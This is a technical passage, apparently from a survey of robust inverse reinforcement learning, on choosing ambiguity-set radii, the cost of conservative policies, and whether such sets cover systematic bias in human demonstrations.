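The designers in the earlier sections often chose the size of an ambiguity set by trying several values and keeping the best. Statistics has a standard rule instead. The designer makes the set large enough to contain the demonstrator's actual behaviour $P$, the distribution that produced the record, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the set $\mathcal{U}_n$ built from $n$ demonstrations contains $P$, the adversary could have picked $P$, so the learner's true loss can't exceed the worst-case loss:

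$$P\in\mathcal{U}_n\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\hat\theta,\tau)\big]\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_n}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\hat\theta,\tau)\big].$$

The inequality therefore also holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call the right side a certificate. The learner needs no extra computation to get it, because it is the value of the problem the learner has just solved. Chen and colleagues' bound for moment sets uses the same argument.

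The implication holds for every $\theta$ at once, so the learner can choose $\hat\theta$ after studying the record. An ordinary average gives no such protection, and a policy chosen because it has the lowest recorded loss will usually have a higher loss on new trips.

### Tolerances for feature averages

For a moment set, the designer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. If the total of feature $j$ on any trajectory lies between 0 and $B_j$, then all $k$ recorded averages are within

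$$t_j=B_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the demonstrator's actual averages with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Abbeel and Ng used this inequality to work out how many demonstrations their learner needed.

In the three-position example with 100 trips, the features are the position, which is at most 2, and its square, which is at most 4. At 95% confidence, their tolerances are 0.30 and 0.59. Suppose the record has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.5. With exact matching, the value of the game was 0.5. With these tolerances, the adversary can split its trips evenly between the two ends, for a mean square of 2, and the value rises to 1. That is the same value as when the learner recorded only the mean, so the second feature no longer helps. With 1,000 trips, the value is still 0.87.

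Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative tolerances because it uses only the range of each feature. Tolerances based on the normal approximation would be a little over half as wide here, but they are only approximately valid for a finite record.

### The radius of a KL ball

The rule for KL balls comes from a classical result about counts. If each trip has one of $K$ outcomes and $\hat P$ is the recorded distribution, then $2n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$ approaches a χ² distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom as $n$ grows. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) therefore gives the radius as

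$$\varepsilon=\frac{\chi^2_{K-1,\,1-\alpha}}{2n}.$$

Two outcomes give one degree of freedom, so the 95% value is 3.84. For 100 trips this gives 0.0192, the radius used earlier for the driver who takes the slower lane 40 times.

The result measures divergence with the recorded distribution first, whereas the KL balls in earlier sections put it second. The difference is negligible for common events at small radii, with a worst-case error rate of 49.8% in this order and 49.7% in the other. But if the record contains no collisions, this order lets the adversary assign a collision a probability of up to 1.9%, as long as the designer has listed collisions as a possible outcome, while the earlier order keeps that probability at zero.

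The radius grows with the number of outcomes, and the χ² rule is only an approximation. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) also shows that, for every $n$, the probability that the divergence exceeds $r$ is at most $(n+1)^K e^{-nr}$. The table shows how each choice affects the lane example, where the recorded error rate is 40%.

| Rule for 95% coverage with 100 trips | Radius | Worst-case error rate |
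|---|---|---|
| χ², 2 outcomes | 0.019 | 50% |
| χ², 10 outcomes | 0.085 | 60% |
| Bound valid for every $n$, 2 outcomes | 0.122 | 64% |

Sorting the same trips into ten outcomes instead of two adds ten points to the worst case, although the learner's mistakes haven't changed. This increase is unnecessary if the designer cares about one fixed learner. That learner's loss is a single average, and the theory of empirical likelihood shows that one degree of freedom is enough for a single average, however many outcomes there are. With ten outcomes, a ball of radius 0.0192 contains the demonstrator's actual behaviour in only about 8% of records, but for large $n$ the worst case over the ball is at least the true loss in about 97.5% of them. A learner chosen from the data needs a somewhat larger radius, because the bound must hold for all the candidates at once.

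*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* describes another way to set the radius. The designer chooses how fast the probability of underestimating the loss should fall as the sample size $n$ grows. If it should fall as $e^{-nr}$, the radius is $r$. The worst case over the KL ball is then the least cautious estimate that achieves this rate.

### Why Wasserstein balls need so much data

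A Wasserstein ball centered on the empirical distribution of the $n$ recorded trajectories must be large enough to contain the demonstrator's true distribution. In *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, Fournier and Guillin (2013) showed how the distance between the two shrinks with $n$. For the distance of order 1 and distributions without heavy tails, it falls like $n^{-1/2}$ in dimension $d=1$, like $n^{-1/2}$ with an extra logarithmic factor in $d=2$, and like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2.

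They explain the slow rate with a cube divided into about $n$ equal cells. If the demonstrator's behaviour is spread evenly over the cube, about half the cells contain no recorded trajectory. The probability in those cells has to move a distance comparable to the width of a cell, which is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$.

A trajectory of 20 steps in two dimensions is a point in 40 dimensions, so halving the radius takes $2^{40}$ times as many demonstrations, or about $10^{12}$. If each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, behaviour is spread evenly, and the ground metric is the largest gap in any coordinate, a single recorded trajectory at the centre of the cube is on average 0.49 away from the demonstrator's other trajectories. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a lower bound that applies to any set of $n$ points. Under the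 same assumptions, the distance between the recorded trajectories and the demonstrator's actual behaviour is at least 0.43 with 100 trajectories and at least 0.34 with a million. A ball around the recorded trajectories with a smaller radius never contains the actual behaviour, however the radius is calculated.

The constants are also a problem. Fournier and Guillin prove that the distance exceeds $x$ with probability at most about $C e^{-cnx^{d}}$ for small $x$, but $C$ and $c$ depend on the dimension and on the unknown distribution. Chaouach and colleagues quote an explicit formula for behaviour in a bounded region. In 40 dimensions at 95% confidence, it gives a radius larger than the whole region until there are about $10^{258}$ trajectories. With fewer, the ball contains every possible distribution, and the demonstrations have no effect.

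The distance can shrink faster for real trajectories than in this example, because a car's position at one step limits where it can be at the next. Fournier and Guillin note that convergence can be much faster for irregular distributions. For example, if a demonstrator always follows one of two routes exactly, the distance falls like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. A designer can also reduce $d$ by measuring distance between feature totals. With three features, halving the radius takes eight times as much data.

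The same difficulty arises when the dynamics are uncertain. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) puts a Wasserstein ball around transition models estimated from separate episodes. The radius shrinks with an exponent of one over the number of state-action pairs, so a problem with ten states and four actions, or 40 state-action pairs, is as hard as the 20-step trajectory.

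### Covering only the loss

The guarantee requires the worst-case loss to be at least the true loss. Coverage ensures this, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that coverage isn't necessary and that the smallest adequate radius often shrinks much faster than $n^{-1/d}$.

MaxEnt IRL with a linear reward shows why. The robust learner adds a penalty of $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to its loss on the recorded trips. The loss on new trips differs from the loss on the recorded trips by $w\cdot(\tilde\mu-\mu)$, which is at most $\|w\|_*\|\tilde\mu-\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the demonstrator's actual feature average and $\tilde\mu$ the recorded one. The penalty therefore covers the difference if the radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds the gap $\|\tilde\mu-\mu\|$, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension of the trajectories. The ball may miss the demonstrator's actual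 distribution by a wide margin, but this doesn't matter for a linear reward because the loss depends on the distribution only through its feature average.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a general rule. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter that minimises the expected loss under the true distribution. They choose the smallest ball that, with probability $1-\alpha$, contains some distribution for which $\theta^*$ is optimal. Suppose a learner estimates a driver's average gap to the car ahead, and the true average is 2.0 seconds but the recorded one is 1.9. Shifting every recorded gap by 0.1 produces a distribution with the right average, so a radius of 0.1 is enough, even if the recorded distribution has quite the wrong shape.

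This radius is typically of order $n^{-1/2}$ and barely depends on the dimension. Blanchet and colleagues give an explicit penalty for a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients. Going from 40 inputs to 400 raises this penalty by about 19%. It performed about as well as a penalty chosen by cross-validation, without repeated training. However, the theory behind the general rule describes what happens as $n$ grows with the dimension held fixed, so it gives no exact guarantee for 50 demonstrations of a long task.

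Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved a bound for finite $n$. With high probability, and for every candidate $\theta$ at once, the true loss is at most the worst-case loss over a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, plus a remainder of about $1/n$. The proof works because, for small radii, the worst case adds roughly the radius times a measure of how fast the loss changes as the data change, and the same quantity limits the sampling error in the average loss.

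Gao's result has three main conditions:

- The demonstrator's distribution can't have heavy tails. Any distribution on a bounded region qualifies for balls of order 1, while balls of order 2 need more.
- The loss must change at a limited rate as the trajectory changes, and for balls of order 2 that rate must itself be smooth. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when two cars touch fails this condition.
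- The set of candidate losses must not be too rich, because the radius grows with the number of parameters.

The constants still make the radius large when there are few demonstrations. For three reward weights in a set of diameter 2 and trajectories in a region of diameter $D$, Gao's formula at roughly 95% confidence gives a radius of about $0.65D$ with 100 demonstrations and $0.08D$ with 10,000. Collecting 10,000 demonstrations is demanding but achievable, unlike collecting $10^{258}$ trajectories.

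A ball sized to cover only one loss gives no guarantee for a different loss. Chaouach and colleagues note that some tasks, such as planning by dynamic programming, require solving several problems under the same uncertainty, and for these they still want the set to contain the true distribution. The same applies to a designer who plans to reuse the demonstrations with a new imitation loss.

### Cross-validation

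Gao observes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. They set aside part of the record, train on the rest with each candidate radius, and keep the radius that gives the lowest loss on the held-out part. The procedure needs no constants and adapts to the real difficulty of the task.

Choosing the radius by cross-validation also gives up the certificate. Cross-validation selects for good average performance on trips like the recorded ones, so the chosen radius may be near zero if the ball doesn't help on average. The worst-case loss at that radius is then not an upper bound with any known confidence.

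A designer can recover a bound by holding out a final batch of demonstrations that is not used for training or for choosing the radius. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the learner's true loss is at most its average on 100 held-out demonstrations plus 0.12, with 95% confidence. This bound needs no ambiguity set, and for one finished learner it will often be tighter than the certificate from a ball. However, the learner can't train on those 100 demonstrations, so the method is impractical when only 20 are available.

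### Bayesian sets

A designer who knows something in advance can use a smaller set. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, studied sets of transition probabilities. The usual set, based on Hoeffding's inequality, contains every distribution over next states whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

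where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With ten states, four actions and 100 transitions each, this is 0.52 at 95% confidence, so the adversary can move about a quarter of the probability.

Russel and Petrik's Bayesian set starts from a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and updates it with the data. The set is the smallest ball around the updated distribution's mean that contains the true probabilities with the required probability. They also tested RSVF, which drops the requirement to cover the truth and only protects against errors that would affect the value functions that matter for the solution. In a simulated invasive-species control problem, the Hoeffding sets were very conservative and the Bayesian sets somewhat less so, while RSVF's bounds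 were almost twice as tight as the Bayesian ones. The robust methods' bounds never failed, although they were designed to fail up to 5% of the time. Russel and Petrik conclude that even RSVF is too cautious, partly because it treats each state separately.

The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior being right. In the lane example, a designer who starts out considering every error rate equally likely would conclude, after 40 errors in 100 trips, that the rate is below 48% with 95% probability. A designer who starts out believing that errors are rare, as if he had already seen one error in 20 trips, would put the limit at 41%. If the driver's true rate is 45%, the second designer's set excludes it. A distribution-free set avoids this problem because it doesn't use a prior, but it is wider.

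### Structured sets

Chaouach and colleagues instead use prior knowledge that parts of the outcome are independent. They build a separate Wasserstein ball for each part and combine the balls into a set they call a hyperrectangle. This set shrinks at the rate for the part with the most dimensions. If a 40-dimensional outcome consists of ten independent blocks of four dimensions, halving the set's size takes 16 times as much data instead of $10^{12}$ times.

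The nominal distribution also changes to include every combination of the recorded blocks, so 100 records of ten blocks give $100^{10}$ of them. This is a much better estimate when the blocks are independent, as disturbances affecting separate robots might be.

The steps of a trajectory aren't independent. Suppose a driver stays in the left lane on half his trips and in the right lane on the others. Splitting each trip in two and recombining the parts independently produces a driver who changes lanes midway on half his trips. The version of the set that contains only independent combinations can never include the real driver, however many trips the learner records. Its coverage is zero, although the calculated coverage is still 95%.

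### Whether demonstrations meet the assumptions

The rules above assume independent samples from a single distribution, but consecutive steps in a demonstration are closely related. A hundred trips of 20 steps contain 2,000 state-action pairs, and a designer who sets $n=2000$ instead of 100 makes a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ about 4.5 times too small. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by counting whole trajectories. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to Markov chains and some other dependent sequences, but leave the corresponding probability bounds to future work. Without those, a designer who treats steps as samples can't attach a confidence level to the radius. Derman and Mannor's formula appears to have this problem, since it counts transitions even though each episode supplies only one estimate of the dynamics. The error is easy to miss when the rate is slow,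 because 20 times as many samples shrink a radius of order $n^{-1/40}$ by only 7%.

Trips by the same person are related too. If five drivers each supply 20 trips, and a fifth of the variation in lane mistakes comes from differences between drivers, the usual correction for grouped data divides the sample size by $1+19\times 0.2=4.8$. The 100 trips then count as about 21 independent ones, so the KL radius should be about 0.092 instead of 0.019, and the worst-case error rate rises from 50% to 61%. However many trips these five drivers supply, they never count as more than 25 independent ones. The correction is needed if the learner must represent drivers in general, but not if it only has to imitate these five.

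The learner may also meet different situations after training. The allowance that Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues make for measurement noise works here too, if the designer knows an upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ on the Wasserstein distance between the distribution that produced the record and the one the learner will face. Distances add along a path, so the radius becomes

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_n(\alpha),$$

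where $\varepsilon_n(\alpha)$ covers sampling error. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The demonstrations can't reveal $\varepsilon_0$, because they all come from one side of the gap. KL divergences don't add in this way, so a designer who uses a KL ball can't simply enlarge the radius by an allowance for change.

### What the bound is about

When all the assumptions hold, the certificate is an upper bound on the learner's expected loss on new data from the distribution that produced the record, or from one within $\varepsilon_0$ of it. That distribution includes the demonstrator's regular mistakes. The confidence level refers to random variation in the sample. If the designer repeated the whole recording many times, the bound would fail in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the learner is nearly as good as it could be, so Dong and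 Zeng needed a separate bound on excess risk.

It also doesn't limit the error in the inferred reward. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define a loss that would measure this error, the squared difference between the demonstrator's true cost and the candidate cost. They point out that the learner can never compute it, because the record contains decisions, not costs.

Blanchet and colleagues' method comes closest to a guarantee about the reward, because it gives a confidence region for a parameter rather than for a loss. In IRL, that parameter would be the weights that best fit the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Those are his true weights only if the model of how he chooses is correct and no other weights fit equally well.

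A reward can have a small suboptimality loss and still predict the driver's choices wrongly when the available roads change. He always takes the free road instead of paying £4 to save 10 minutes. That choice is optimal whether he values a minute at £0.10 or £0.39, so both values have a suboptimality loss of zero on his observed behaviour. But if a new road opens that saves 10 minutes for £3, he would ignore it at £0.10 a minute and take it at £0.39.

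## How conservative are the resulting policies and rewards?

A set large enough to contain the demonstrator's actual behaviour usually also contains behaviour the demonstrator would never produce, and the learner accounts for that too. Chaouach and colleagues say this is why large balls lead to conservative bounds. The conservatism can appear in the policy, the guarantee or the learned reward, and a method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

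### Measuring the cost

The most direct measure of conservatism is how much worse the robust learner performs on average than the ordinary learner under normal conditions. In the utility simulations described earlier, the robust learner's average error was 10% higher. Outside simulations, nobody knows the true reward, so an experimenter can usually compare only how closely each learner imitates the demonstrator.

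The gap between the worst-case value and the value the learner achieves shows how pessimistic the guarantee is. Derman and Mannor prove that, for their Wasserstein set over dynamics, the worst-case value falls below the average over the estimated models by at most a constant times the set's radius. The constant is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 110 times larger. A wide gap doesn't imply a bad policy. In the three-position example with only the mean recorded, a learner in the middle had a worst-case loss of 1 but lost only 0.5 against a demonstrator who went to the middle on half his trips, and no other position would have done better.

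Conservatism can also shrink the reward. The Wasserstein penalty cut the weight on position from 0.30 to 0.15 at a radius of 0.1, and to zero at 0.2. Halving every weight doesn't change the optimal policy, but shrinkage matters when the designer adds another penalty to the reward. If she subtracts 0.2 for the fuel used per unit of position, a learner with a weight of 0.30 will use fuel to gain position, and one with a weight of 0.15 won't. If the feature were distance from pedestrians, the more conservative estimate would make a car keep less distance from them.

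### Where the caution comes from

Weak features are one source. In the three-position example, adding the mean square halved the value of the game.

An adversary can also choose possibilities that are very unlikely given the demonstrations. For example, LPAL, a linear programming method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, trains the learner against the worst-case reward. Brown and colleagues point out that its adversary penalises whatever the learner does most differently from the demonstrator, even if the resulting reward contradicts the demonstrations.

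Optimising for the worst case also treats the environment as an opponent, which it may not be. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a drone in wind, where the wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies. Several policies may share the best worst case but perform differently without an opponent, and the paper proposes choosing the one that then performs best. This would break the tie in the three-position example by choosing the middle, without worsening the worst case.

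### Budgets for each step and for the whole trip

Suppose a road has 20 stretches, and the adversary may push the car off each one with probability 5%. The chance that it pushes the car off at least once is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 0.64. If the destination is worth 10, the worst-case value of the road is 3.6, and the learner would prefer a safe road to somewhere worth 6. If the adversary may instead alter 5% of whole trips, the worst-case value is 9.5. Limiting the adversary to a probability of about 0.26% on each stretch would give the same value.

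Moment sets and balls around whole trajectories have a single budget for the trip. Separate budgets are common when the dynamics are uncertain, because rectangularity keeps planning easy. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that using separate budgets assumes everything goes wrong at once, which rarely happens. They limit how many times the dynamics can deviate from the learner's model during a trip.

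If deviations are independent, the limit can be calculated from how often they occur. Suppose each of the 20 stretches has a 10% chance of being icy, and ice causes the 5% chance of sliding off. By their formula, at most six stretches are icy with probability at least 95% (the smallest number for which this holds is four). With a limit of six, the worst-case value is 7.4, so the learner now takes the road.

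The planner keeps track of the remaining budget along with the state:

1. For each state and each remaining budget, consider every action.
2. Compute the action's value if the adversary leaves the dynamics alone and keeps its budget.
3. Compute the value if the adversary picks the worst dynamics and has one fewer deviation left.
4. Take the lower of the two as the action's worst-case value, and choose the action for which this is highest.

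In the earlier example with two bridges, only one of which can be icy, this gives the correct value of 7.2 instead of 6.4. With 50 bridges, up to 25 of which can be icy, it needs only 1,300 values.

The method requires the learner to know how much of the budget the adversary has used. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this a significant departure from the usual model, in which the learner sees only states and actions. For example, a learner that sees a car slide off a bridge doesn't know whether the bridge was icy or the driver was unlucky. Mannor and colleagues argue that a signal often accompanies the deviation, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard in general if the learner can't observe deviations.

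One test of the idea used a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. On an average day 10 customers come, but on a rush day 20 arrive at once. A planner that budgeted for about the expected number of rush days did almost as well as one that knew how likely a rush was. Planners that assumed no rushes, or a possible rush every day, did worse. The test favoured the budgeted planner, because rush days occurred independently and choosing the best budget required knowing how often they occur. Without that independence, the budget can be too small. If one cold night ices the whole road, all 20 stretches deviate together, and the true value is 3.6 when the learner counted on at least 7.4.

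### When robustness changes nothing

Robust training can also produce the same model as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for classifiers trained against the worst-case distribution in a KL ball or any other f-divergence ball.

Their simplest theorem uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because all mistakes count equally, the adversary can only raise their weight as a group, and for a given radius the worst-case error rate depends only on the original error rate. At a KL radius of 0.0192, an error rate of 40% becomes 49.7% in the worst case, and 30% becomes 39.2%. The classifier with fewer recorded errors therefore always has the lower worst case, and both kinds of training select it, unless the set is so large that the worst case reaches 100%.

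In practice, training replaces the 0–1 loss with a smoother one, such as the logarithmic loss. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the robust solution still makes the best predictions for the training distribution. With finite data and two classes, a solution of the robust problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily and makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments, KL-robust training had a higher error rate than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons on data like the training data, and it performed better in only two when the mix of categories changed.

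The theorem about 0–1 loss also applies to imitation when each recorded item has a loss of 0 or 1 and the adversary can reweight every item separately. For example, if a learner chooses one lane per trip and its loss is the number of wrong lanes, optimizing against a KL ball around the trips doesn't change its choice.

The result fails when some mistakes have a larger loss than others. Suppose an erratic policy makes four wrong turns on 10% of trips, and a steady one makes a single wrong turn on 50% of trips. The erratic policy has the lower average, 0.4 against 0.5. At a radius of 0.0192, its worst case is 0.65, against 0.60 for the steady policy, so the robust learner chooses the steady policy instead. Distance losses and losses summed along a trajectory usually behave this way.

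Robustness can change the reward learned by MaxEnt IRL without changing the decision. Suppose a driver takes the faster lane on 60% of trips. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL gives that lane a reward advantage of 0.41, the logarithm of the odds. With a KL ball of radius 0.0192, the robust learner assigns the faster lane a probability of 50.3%, and the lane's advantage falls to 0.01. A policy that always takes the lane with the higher reward stays the same, but the reward now gives almost no indication of how strongly the driver prefers the faster lane.

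Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. In their alternative, the designer sorts the examples into groups and the adversary can change only the groups' proportions. The table compares the error rates, in percent, of this method and ordinary training on some of their datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, usual mix | Grouped training, usual mix | Ordinary training, worst mix | Grouped training, worst mix |
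|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Phishing (websites) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13.3 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 17.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 43.0 |

Grouping gave protection in most cases, but it nearly doubled the usual error rate on the letters. Demonstrations could be grouped by driver, road or weather, much as Re-Mix grouped robot data by domain.

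### Averaging over bad rewards

Brown and colleagues soften the worst case over rewards. They start from a posterior, which is a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations, and draw samples from it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst few per cent of those samples. Their method, BROIL, solves

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big],$$

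where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0, for pure caution, and 1, for the plain average. With $\alpha=0.95$, CVaR covers the worst 5%.

Suppose a robot can cross a patch of red floor or take a detour with a reward of −5. Crossing has a reward of −2 under most of 1,000 sampled reward functions and −20 under the rest.

| Samples in which crossing costs 20 | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% | Worst cost |
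|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 11 | 20 |

A robot that prepares for the worst sample always takes the detour. A robot that uses CVaR alone crosses when five samples are bad and takes the detour when 25 are. With 25 bad samples, a robot that uses both terms crosses if $\lambda$ is above 0.70.

CVaR is itself a worst case over a smaller set of distributions. The average cost of the worst 5% of samples is the highest average an adversary can reach by reweighting the samples without multiplying any sample's probability by more than 20. One outlier among 1,000 equally weighted samples can therefore get at most 2% of the weight.

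### Measuring against the demonstrator

BROIL can also use regret, which subtracts the demonstrator's value under the same reward from the learner's. Using regret can reverse the learner's decision. Suppose the long way home crosses eight white cells, and a shortcut crosses two white cells and one red. The demonstrator, who started elsewhere, also crossed eight white cells.

| Possible costs | Long way | Short cut | Extra cost of short cut over demonstrator |
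|---|---|---|---|
| White 1, red 10 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| White 3, red 4 | 24 | 10 | −14 |

A learner that minimises its worst-case total cost takes the short cut, because the long way could have a total cost of 24, while a learner that minimises its worst-case regret takes the long way, which is never worse than what the demonstrator did.

Brown and colleagues saw the same reversal on a small grid with one demonstration that avoided red cells. With $\lambda=0$, the total-value version crossed a red cell near the exit, because white cells might also have low rewards, while the regret version avoided red cells altogether. As $\lambda$ grew, the regret version took more shortcuts.

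"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares its method, BROIL, with MaxEnt IRL and LPAL, which try to match the demonstrator's feature counts. MaxEnt IRL sometimes moved away from the exit, and LPAL avoided red cells but often took a long time to leave. BROIL had a better average and a better CVaR across the posterior. However, the comparison scored every method on the same 2,000 sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised for, and neither competitor used them. The result shows that BROIL solves its own problem well, but not that its policy would be better under the demonstrator's true reward.

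Another experiment used a prior over costs instead of demonstrations. A factory can replace a machine's parts or risk damage that grows as the machine ages. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaced the parts. With $\lambda=0$, it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate settings greatly improved the worst 1% of outcomes and slightly worsened the average.

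The optimisation is a linear program, which took about two minutes to solve on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 cells. Sampling the posterior is harder, since the usual method solves a planning problem for every sample. The posterior also depends on a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. Brown and colleagues used one that allows occasional random errors, so even the most cautious policy departed from the demonstration in one state.

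### Setting a target instead of a radius

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) argues that a ball may have to be unnecessarily large to include the distribution the learner will face, and that its radius is hard to choose and interpret. Robust satisficing starts from the highest average loss $T$ that the designer would accept. It then looks for the learner whose loss rises above that target as slowly as possible when the distribution moves away from the record:

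$$\min_{\theta,\ \kappa\ge 0}\ \kappa\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,\tau)\big]\le T+\kappa\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } Q.$$

A learner's loss is at most the target plus its fragility, $\kappa$, times the distance between the demonstrator's behaviour and the record. Suppose the three-position record splits the trips 25%, 50% and 25%, and the target is 0.6. A learner at either end has an average loss of 1 on the recorded trips, so it can't meet the target. A learner in the middle has an average loss of 0.5 and a fragility of 0.8. If the demonstrator's behaviour is 0.3 away from the record, the middle learner's loss is at most $0.6+0.8\times0.3=0.84$.

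*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a related version that finds the largest set whose worst case still meets the target. Here that set is a ball of radius 0.1. The fragility version also limits the loss outside this ball, where an ordinary robust learner has no guarantee.

A target is easier to discuss than a radius when the loss has familiar units, such as metres from the human driver's line, but setting one doesn't show how likely the learner is to meet it. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the idea to single outcomes instead of averages, and measures how far each outcome is from its prediction.

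### What the designer gives up

| Design choice | Protection lost |
|---|---|
| Add features to a moment set | The set is less likely to contain the actual behaviour, unless the tolerances grow |
| Break ties by ordinary performance | None, but it helps only when there are ties |
| Use one budget for the whole trip | Faults that persist from step to step |
| Reweight groups instead of single trips | Changes within a group |
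| Use CVaR instead of the worst reward | Rewards that the posterior considers very unlikely |
| Use regret instead of total value | Outcomes that are bad for the learner but no better for the demonstrator |
| Set a target instead of a radius | A stated confidence level, unless the designer also works out how far the truth may be from the record |

Breaking ties only adds computation, so a designer can always do it. The choice among the other options depends on what she knows. A whole-trip budget suits a road with scattered patches of ice, while a car with worn brakes needs protection at every step. Regret suits a skilled demonstrator, because a learner compared with a poor one can score well and still drive badly.

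## Does a set sized for sampling error cover systematic human bias?

A set sized for sampling error covers systematic human bias only while demonstrations are scarce. Statistical rules make the set just large enough to contain the demonstrator's actual behaviour, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the gap between actual and intended behaviour stays the same size.

The argument for a Wasserstein ball has three steps. Let $P$ be the actual behaviour, $I$ the intended behaviour and $\hat P_n$ the record of $n$ demonstrations. The size of the bias is $b=d(P,I)$, where $d$ is the distance used to measure the ball's radius $\varepsilon_n$.

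1. The designer chooses $\varepsilon_n$ so that $d(\hat P_n,P)\le\varepsilon_n$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This radius falls towards zero as $n$ grows.
2. By the triangle inequality, $d(\hat P_n,I)\ge b-d(\hat P_n,P)$. So whenever the ball contains $P$, the record is at least $b-\varepsilon_n$ away from $I$.
3. Once $\varepsilon_n$ is less than $b/2$, that distance exceeds the radius, and $I$ lies outside the ball.

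A ball can't contain both the demonstrator's actual and intended behaviour if its radius is less than half the bias, which is the distance between the two. If such a ball contains the actual behaviour with 95% probability, it contains the intended behaviour with at most 5% probability.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but the outcome is the same. As the recorded proportions approach the actual ones, the divergence of intended behaviour from the record approaches a fixed positive number or infinity, while the radius shrinks to zero.

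### A driver who takes the wrong road too often

Suppose a driver chooses between roads A and B every morning. He would take A on 80% of mornings without bias, but his bias lowers this to 60%. The table shows the probability that a set built from his record contains the unbiased 80%. The Hoeffding interval is also a Wasserstein ball if swapping one road for the other counts as a distance of 1.

| Recorded choices | Hoeffding radius | Chance it contains 80% | KL radius | Chance it contains 80/20 |
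|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 94.5% | 0.192 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.019 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | Practically 0 | 0.002 | Practically 0 |

The Hoeffding interval contains the actual 60% more than 99% of the time in every row. The KL ball excludes the intended behaviour sooner because its radius is less conservative. The divergence of the intended 80/20 split from the actual 60/40 split is about 0.092, and the radius $3.84/(2n)$ drops below that after about 21 choices.

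The Hoeffding radius falls below a bias of size $b$ once $n$ exceeds $1.84/b^2$. That takes 46 choices for this driver's bias of 0.2, about 740 for a bias of 0.05, and about 4,600 for 0.02.

Covering the intended behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learner performs well. Suppose the learner loses 1 whenever it takes a different road from the driver, and the driver took A on six of ten recorded mornings. The interval then runs from 17% to 100%, and the robust learner chooses a road by tossing a coin, for an average loss of 0.5 against the intended behaviour. With 1,000 mornings at 60%, the interval no longer contains the intended behaviour, but the learner always takes A and its average loss is only 0.2.

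The missing coverage does harm when the bias changes which option the driver takes most often. If the driver takes A on only 45% of 1,000 mornings, the learner always takes B. Its worst-case loss over the set is 0.49, but its loss against the intended behaviour is 0.8.

### Biases that a moment set can't detect

As its tolerances tighten, a moment set approaches the set of all policies with the same average features as the demonstrator's actual behaviour, rather than a single distribution. If his intended behaviour also has those averages, the set will cover it however much data is collected.

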